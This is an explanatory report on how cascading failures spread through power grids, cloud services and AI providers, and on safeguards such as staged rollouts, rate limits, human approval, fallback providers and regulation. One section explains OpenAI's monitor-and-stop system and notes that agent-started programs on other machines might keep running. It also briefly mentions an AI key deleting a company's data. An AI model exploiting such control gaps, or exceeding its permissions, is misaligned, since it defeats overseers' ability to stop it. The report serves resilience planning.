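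In July, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) ordered NERC to submit the first binding standards for computing loads by the end of the year. The standards had passed a final industry ballot by October. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that they would cover computing sites of 50 MW or more on high-voltage connections. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November.

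NERC's first standards cover connection requirements and data for planners' models. They don't require data centres to stay connected during a brief voltage dip, an ability known as ride-through. Wharton expects NERC to add that requirement in 2027. PJM wants to move sooner. Its ride-through rules would apply to new sites from 16 January 2027, and existing sites would have at least another year to comply. PJM believes these rules would have reduced the effects of the July event if data centres had followed them.

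Solar and wind equipment also used to disconnect during minor disturbances, according to PJM, until new guidelines encouraged its owners to change the controls. Data-centre owners may be harder to persuade, because switching to backup power early protects their computers while everyone else bears the risk to the grid.

### Cutting demand and working by hand

When a grid runs short of power, automatic load shedding disconnects some customers to keep power on for the rest. Britain's system did this on 9 August 2019, after a lightning strike led to the loss of about 1,900 MW of supply. Relays cut off about 1.1 million customers, the frequency recovered, and everyone had power again within about 45 minutes. But the low frequency had also shut down some trains, and rail disruption lasted much longer because several had to wait for a technician to restart them.

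Load shedding might have prevented the 2003 blackout too. In the investigators' simulations, disconnecting about 1,500 MW of demand in northern Ohio before the fourth line failed would probably have stopped the cascade. FirstEnergy's operators could have done this by hand, but they didn't know they needed to.

In 2025, automatic load shedding began in Spain and Portugal but didn't stop the grid from collapsing. Load shedding disconnects customers to correct a shortage of power, but this collapse began with high voltage, which disconnecting customers tends to raise further. For the same reason, load shedding would be the wrong response to data centres disconnecting from the grid. Operators would instead have to reduce generation and absorb reactive power.

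Data centres can help when power is short if they reduce their demand gradually and on request. A Texas law from 2025 requires large new electricity users to be able to cut their consumption in some emergencies. AI companies could do this by postponing training runs, which are easier to delay than hospital operations.

Manual operation helps mainly before or after a fast collapse. In December 2015, intruders took over control-room computers in Ukraine and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual switches and they knew how to use them. A utility that lets AI run its equipment would need to keep manual switches and crews who can operate them.

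## What can slow or stop a cascade?

A safeguard can change the number of systems a fault first reaches, the spread factor R, the step time or the response time. In an earlier example, a shared flaw disables 100 systems, each starts a cascade with R = 3 and a ten-minute step, and people stop the cascades after an hour. The table shows how much each figure matters by changing one at a time, either doubling the step time or halving one of the others.

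| Change | Systems failed after the response |
|---|---|
| None | 109,300 |
| The flaw reaches 50 systems at first | 54,650 |
| R is 1.5 | about 3,200 |
| Each step takes 20 minutes | 4,000 |
| The response takes 30 minutes | 4,000 |

Halving the number of systems the flaw reaches first helps least, but that number is often easy to cut by far more than half. If the flaw had first gone to 1% of the systems, one would have failed at the start and a total of 1,093 by the end of the hour.

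### Releasing changes in stages

In a staged rollout, a company gives a change to a few users, watches for trouble and then widens the release. The trial has to be large enough for the fault to appear. If a fault spoils a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault appears in one conversation out of 10,000, a trial of 10,000 conversations has a 63% chance of including at least one case, and a trial of 30,000 has a 95% chance. Somebody must also recognise the case as a fault, which may take several examples.

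Limited use can reveal failures that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that showed new kinds of failure when a few employees used it. The company paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited use. The pause caused little disruption because no customer depended on the model.

Settings and data files need the same caution as programs. Google reported that faulty data spread worldwide within seconds in its June 2025 cloud outage. The code that read the data had no switch for turning it on region by region, and Google concluded that such a switch would have exposed the fault in testing. Staging has the drawback of delaying urgent fixes like PHP's. Undoing a change can also make things worse if the old version no longer works properly, as at Knight Capital.

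Customers can stage an update themselves if each stays on a set model version and they switch at different times. Suppose 1,000 customers move to a new version on random days over 60 days. If someone finds a flaw on the third day, only about 50 have moved. But providers retire old versions, and Anthropic, for example, promises at least 60 days' notice. If most customers wait until the last week before retirement, they lose this protection.

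### Keeping customers and regions apart

Isolation limits how far a failure spreads by dividing a service into parts that can fail separately. Suppose eight servers handle all customers, and one customer's unusual requests crash any server that receives them. All eight could fail in turn. If the provider splits the servers into four pairs, each serving a quarter of the customers, those requests crash only one pair and only that quarter loses service.

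Amazon's engineers use a better arrangement called shuffle sharding, which gives customers different combinations of servers. There are 28 ways to choose two servers from eight, so only about 3.6% of customers share both servers with the customer causing the trouble. The others still have at least one working server, provided it can carry the load. The method gives no protection if all eight servers run the same faulty software.

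Separate regions may also share more systems than their customers realise. Tom's Hardware, a technology site, reported that the October 2025 error in Amazon's Virginia data centres affected people as far away as Australia and the UK. A provider can test for such links by disconnecting one region from the others. Truly isolating regions is expensive because each needs its own control systems and spare capacity.

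### Limiting what each failure can do

Narrow permissions lower R. Shelby recommends giving AI components short-lived credentials that cover only their task, and restricting which outside systems they can contact. A key that could only manage web addresses would have prevented the deletion at PocketOS.

Rate limits leave a permission in place but restrict how fast anyone can use it. After the 2017 storage outage, Amazon changed the tool its operator had used incorrectly. The tool now removes servers more slowly and blocks any removal that would take part of the system below its minimum capacity. A similar limit could let an AI agent delete ten records an hour but not a whole database.

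Limits on retries prevent overloads from sustaining themselves. The service in the earlier example could handle 1,000 requests a second and normally received 800, but retries raised the load to about 2,050. If its users' programs could make only one retry for every ten new requests, it would receive at most 880 and would recover once its servers returned. The limit would also cause some requests to fail that would have succeeded with another retry.

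Google's 2025 outage lasted longer in one large region because its servers lacked such a limit. Engineers had an emergency switch in place everywhere within 40 minutes, but recovery in that region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. The restarting servers there didn't wait for random intervals between attempts, so they all contacted the same database at once.

A limit can also block legitimate work. A hospital may need ten times its usual order of oxygen in an emergency, so someone must have the authority to raise the limit quickly.

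### Making each step wait for a person

Human approval slows each step of a cascade, but it tends to become less effective when it is needed most. Suppose a reviewer can properly check 60 actions an hour and an AI agent normally proposes 50. If a fault makes the agent propose 500, the reviewer must either let a backlog grow by 440 actions an hour or approve actions without reading them. A safer design pauses the agent when the queue reaches a set length.

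Isolating an AI system can reduce how many actions people need to approve. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that restricting its programming tool's access to files and networks cut approval requests by 84% in internal use. This leaves people more attention for the remaining requests, though the figure doesn't measure whether they judged those better.

A delay can help even when nobody reviews each action. If large payments wait 30 minutes before leaving the bank, anyone who notices an error can cancel them. However, the delay also holds up every correct payment.

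### How fast can OpenAI stop a model?

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, states that the company can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. That figure excludes the time needed to notice a failure and decide what to do.

OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system covers research work, including data processing and training and evaluation runs that sample a model's output. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that it covers all research jobs on frontier models, OpenAI's most advanced, and that the company is extending it to other research. The 35-second figure doesn't apply to ChatGPT or the API, which have separate arrangements for withdrawing a model.

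When a monitor detects a problem, it sends the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output, the software checks its permission and refuses the request. This refusal can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because the software keeps recent permissions in temporary storage. A program that an agent has already started on another computer might keep running.

If Control Room fails, the software refuses all the requests it covers. This prevents a faulty control system from leaving models unsupervised, but it also means that a failure in Control Room can hold up OpenAI's research. This is sensible for work that can wait, but it would be dangerous for an ambulance service.

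Noticing a problem can take much longer than stopping it. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and that a run stops if staff can't clear the flag in that window. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it watches. If each step of a cascade took ten minutes, a faster alert would limit the spread much more than an instant stop would.

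Wrong answers take even longer to notice. Shelby gives the example of a lender that starts serving a new group of customers. Its credit model scores every application on time, but the scores become less and less accurate. The lender can check whether applicants still resemble the people in the training data and whether borrowers repay as the model predicted. Since borrowers may not default for months, the first check gives an earlier warning.

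### When should a provider switch off a faulty model?

Stopping a faulty model protects users from its errors but cuts off every service that needs it. In principle, stopping does less harm if

p × W > N

p is the share of answers that are wrong, W is the average harm from a wrong answer, and N is the average harm from having no answer. The next figures are invented, with p = 2%.

| Use | Harm per wrong answer | Expected harm per answer | Harm per missing answer | Less harmful choice |
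|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop assistant | €50 | €1 | €2 | Keep it running |
| Medicine checker with a pharmacist as backup | €10,000 | €200 | €20 | Stop it |
| Medicine checker with no backup | €10,000 | €200 | €500 | Keep it running |

All three products may use the same model, so a single decision for all of them will be wrong for at least one. The provider also rarely knows what its customers use the model for, and in the first hour it may not know how many answers are wrong. A working fallback lowers N, which makes it safer to stop the model early.

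Without stopping the whole model, the provider can restore the previous version, block only the affected kind of request, or let agents read and answer but not act. It can also warn customers and let them decide what to do, though a warning at 3 a.m. will reach few of the people who could act on it. If it stops the whole model, its customers may switch to rivals and overload them, so it should warn those companies and later bring customers back in groups.

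Contracts could settle some questions before an outage, including who can order a stop and which customers get a phone call. Disagreements between lawyers during an outage slow the response.

### Does a second provider help?

Using several providers protects well against an ordinary outage at one of them. Suppose each provider is unavailable 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year.

| Arrangement | Hours without service a year |
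|---|---|
| One provider | 44 |
| Two with independent failures | 0.2 |
| Two, with a tenth of each one's downtime shared | 4.6 |
| The same two, if one switch in five fails | 12 |

When two providers share a cloud company or data centre, the second loses most of its theoretical benefit but still cuts downtime by almost 90%. An unreliable switch between them then more than doubles the remaining downtime. One remedy is to use both providers every day, so that staff know the backup works. The payments company Form3 does this with its cloud suppliers, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026).

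A second provider is less useful against wrong answers, because different models make correlated errors. Disagreement between two models can reveal a fault, but agreement is weak evidence that both are right. Software that connects a company to several models can itself become a chokepoint, as LiteLLM did.

Switching can also overload the remaining providers. If one of three equal providers failed and all its customers switched, each of the other two would need 50% spare capacity. If emergency services and hospitals made up 5% of requests and only they switched, each would need 2.5%. Reserving capacity for such users therefore seems more realistic than promising a substitute to everyone. Those customers would have to pay for the capacity even in years when they didn't use it, and somebody would have to decide who qualifies.

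### A fallback that people have practised

A fallback that doesn't use AI protects against both failures at a shared supplier and errors that several models share. In 2019, a cyberattack disabled many computers at the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro, but workers kept some plants running with printed orders and manual controls. The attack still cost the company tens of millions of dollars.

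People's skills can fade while the AI is working. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths during bowel examinations. When the doctors worked without AI, they found precancerous growths in 22.4% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before the centres introduced it. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the drop.

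Backup staffing can shrink too, because spare employees look like waste while the AI works. If a call centre is the fallback for an AI assistant, the company could test it by turning off the assistant for an afternoon and counting how many customers wait too long. A test on a quiet day is weak evidence of how the call centre would cope during a nationwide outage, when more people call.

Exercises across many organisations can reveal problems that one company can't see. In June 2024 the US agency CISA held a four-hour exercise in which more than 50 specialists from government and industry responded to a simulated security incident in an AI system. It held a second exercise later that year and published a guide to sharing information in January 2025. The exercises tested communication between organisations, but not how long services could continue without AI.

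In January 2026 the British parliament's Treasury Committee called for stress tests of AI in finance. The Bank of England's market simulations examine how trading agents behave, which is only part of the problem. A fuller test could cut off a dozen banks' access to one model for four hours and count the requests that reach each backup. A harder version would leave the model running but make 2% of its answers wrong, without telling staff when the errors began.

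### Which suppliers do regulators oversee?

The UK has special rules for critical third parties, suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. The Treasury chooses them, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority oversee them jointly. By 17 November 2026, Wraight reports, the Treasury had named nine:

- **From 13 July:** the British or European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle.
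- **Added in November:** BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3.

OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, although Shelby had expected the Treasury to include major AI providers. The law doesn't cap the list, but the government wants to keep it small. Oversight covers only specified services that matter to the financial system, so a model sold through a designated cloud company isn't necessarily included.

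Nikhil Rathi, who heads the Financial Conduct Authority, justified the regime by pointing out that one provider can serve thousands of firms, according to International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*. Banks remain responsible for their own suppliers and must show that their important services can survive severe but plausible disruption. The regulators are still deciding how to recover the cost of oversight and want views by 19 January 2027, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

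The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms since January 2025. It covers AI systems that support financial services just as it covers other technology. The EU's first list of critical providers, from November 2025, had 19 names, including the big cloud companies, IBM, SAP, Deutsche Telekom and the data-centre company Equinix, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

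EU supervisors can inspect these providers and make recommendations. If a provider doesn't deal with a serious risk, national authorities can, as a last resort, make financial firms suspend use of the service. A suspension would create another shutdown dilemma, although the firms would probably have time to prepare.

These rules concern whether a service can continue, while the EU's AI Act is mainly about whether an AI system is safe and trustworthy. Shelby argues that a system can satisfy rules like the AI Act's and still fail the continuity rules, because an accurate, well-documented model may have no substitute.

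### Reports in days, failures in minutes

Most reporting deadlines are far too long to help stop a fast cascade. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and its voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines for these reports that depend on the harm. The Act's separate reporting duties for high-risk AI systems start later, because a provisional agreement in May 2026 moved the main obligations to December 2027 and August 2028.

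An Illinois bill gives AI developers 72 hours to report critical safety failures, according to CPO Magazine. DORA sets a shorter deadline for financial firms.

| Rule and event | First report due |
|---|---|
| DORA: major technology incident | 4 hours after the firm classes it as major, and at most 24 hours after discovery |
| EU Code: serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Illinois: critical AI safety failure | 72 hours |
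| EU Code: serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code: death | 10 days |
| EU Code: other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The Code's deadlines start when the provider learns that its model was involved. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, so even a report filed at the two-day deadline would arrive long after the damage from a similar AI failure had spread.

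Faster reporting is possible, since US telephone companies must notify the regulator of a large outage within two hours. ProMarket raises the possibility of similar rules for cloud companies, which would have to report outages and offer customers backup options. Stopping a cascade would require even faster communication, such as automatic alerts and direct phone lines to the customers who most need the service.

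Slower reports can still help investigators find failures that last weeks, warn companies with the same flaw and identify suppliers common to several incidents. They also give engineers the step times and load figures they need for contingency analysis. But someone has to compare the reports. After Hugging Face announced its break-in on 16 July 2026, OpenAI took four days to connect it with its own agents.

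### Would smaller providers be safer?

After the outages of November 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, blamed excessive reliance on a few companies. Mir (2026), in *Outage Chaos*, argues that losing a vital service by accident can do the same harm as a government-ordered internet shutdown. Mir proposes stronger antitrust law and rules that make rival services work together (interoperability). Hongo (2026), in *Tech Monopolies Make Outages Worse*, accepts that the outages may have had different causes but sees dependence on one company or system as their common feature.

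Large providers may fail less often and repair flaws sooner. When serious flaws appeared in Microsoft's Exchange email software in March 2021, Microsoft's own hosted service was unaffected. About 82,000 of the nearly 400,000 servers that organisations ran themselves still lacked the fix ten days after its release. But Microsoft's hosted email failed for almost a day in November 2026, and its customers couldn't repair it themselves.

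Relying on one large provider can reduce total downtime but cause larger simultaneous outages. In an invented example, one large provider serves 1,000 hospitals and is down 0.1% of the time, so the hospitals lose a total of 8,760 hours of service a year. If ten smaller providers each serve 100 hospitals and are down 0.5% of the time, the total is 43,800 hours. But the large provider cuts off all 1,000 hospitals at once for almost nine hours a year. If the smaller providers fail independently, three or more are down together, cutting off at least 300 hospitals, for only about eight minutes a year.

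The smaller providers are safer if hospitals can help their neighbours through a local failure but not a national one. They lose much of that advantage if they all rent the same data centres or use the same model. Removing hubs also made some of Cachero's simulated cascades larger.

Antitrust law may be a poor tool for limiting cascades. ProMarket points out that the law punishes abuse of market power but does not require resilience, and that a US court found Google had a search monopoly but declined to break up the company. *Systemically Important Technology* suggests borrowing from the rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, which made the largest banks hold more capital and plan for their own failure. Similar rules could make AI providers keep spare capacity and plan how customers would leave.

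Interoperability seems the most promising part of the EFF's proposal. It makes substitutes easier to use without requiring a breakup, though customers still need spare capacity at another provider.

### Why insurers keep cover low

Insurance normally works because few clients have losses in the same year. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of losing €1 million. It expects to pay €10 million a year. If the losses are independent, €20 million will almost always cover a year's claims. If all the companies depend on one AI model and have their losses together, the insurer pays nothing in most years but has a 1% chance each year of owing €1 billion.

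The expected loss is still €10,000 per company, but the insurer must have another €980 million available. If investors want 8% a year for providing it, each company's premium rises by about €78,000. Signing up more clients with the same supplier only increases the possible loss.

In *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) surveyed 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance in six countries. More than 90% wanted cover for AI risks, and over two thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. A 10% increase is far smaller than the one in this example. Demand was also higher among companies that had suffered severe AI failures, which could leave insurers with the riskiest clients.

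Jia and colleagues expect insurers to be reluctant to offer high limits, partly because they can't easily check how a client uses AI. Some insurers are testing policies that pay automatically when a measured event occurs, such as an outage of a certain length. These policies can pay quickly, but insurers could still face thousands of claims on one day. Cyber policies often exclude the first eight to 12 hours of an interruption, so the AI outages of September 2026 would have been too short for a claim under many of them.

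Insurers could still help find chokepoints. An insurer that asks all its clients which model, cloud provider and backup they use may notice that hundreds of them gave the same answers.
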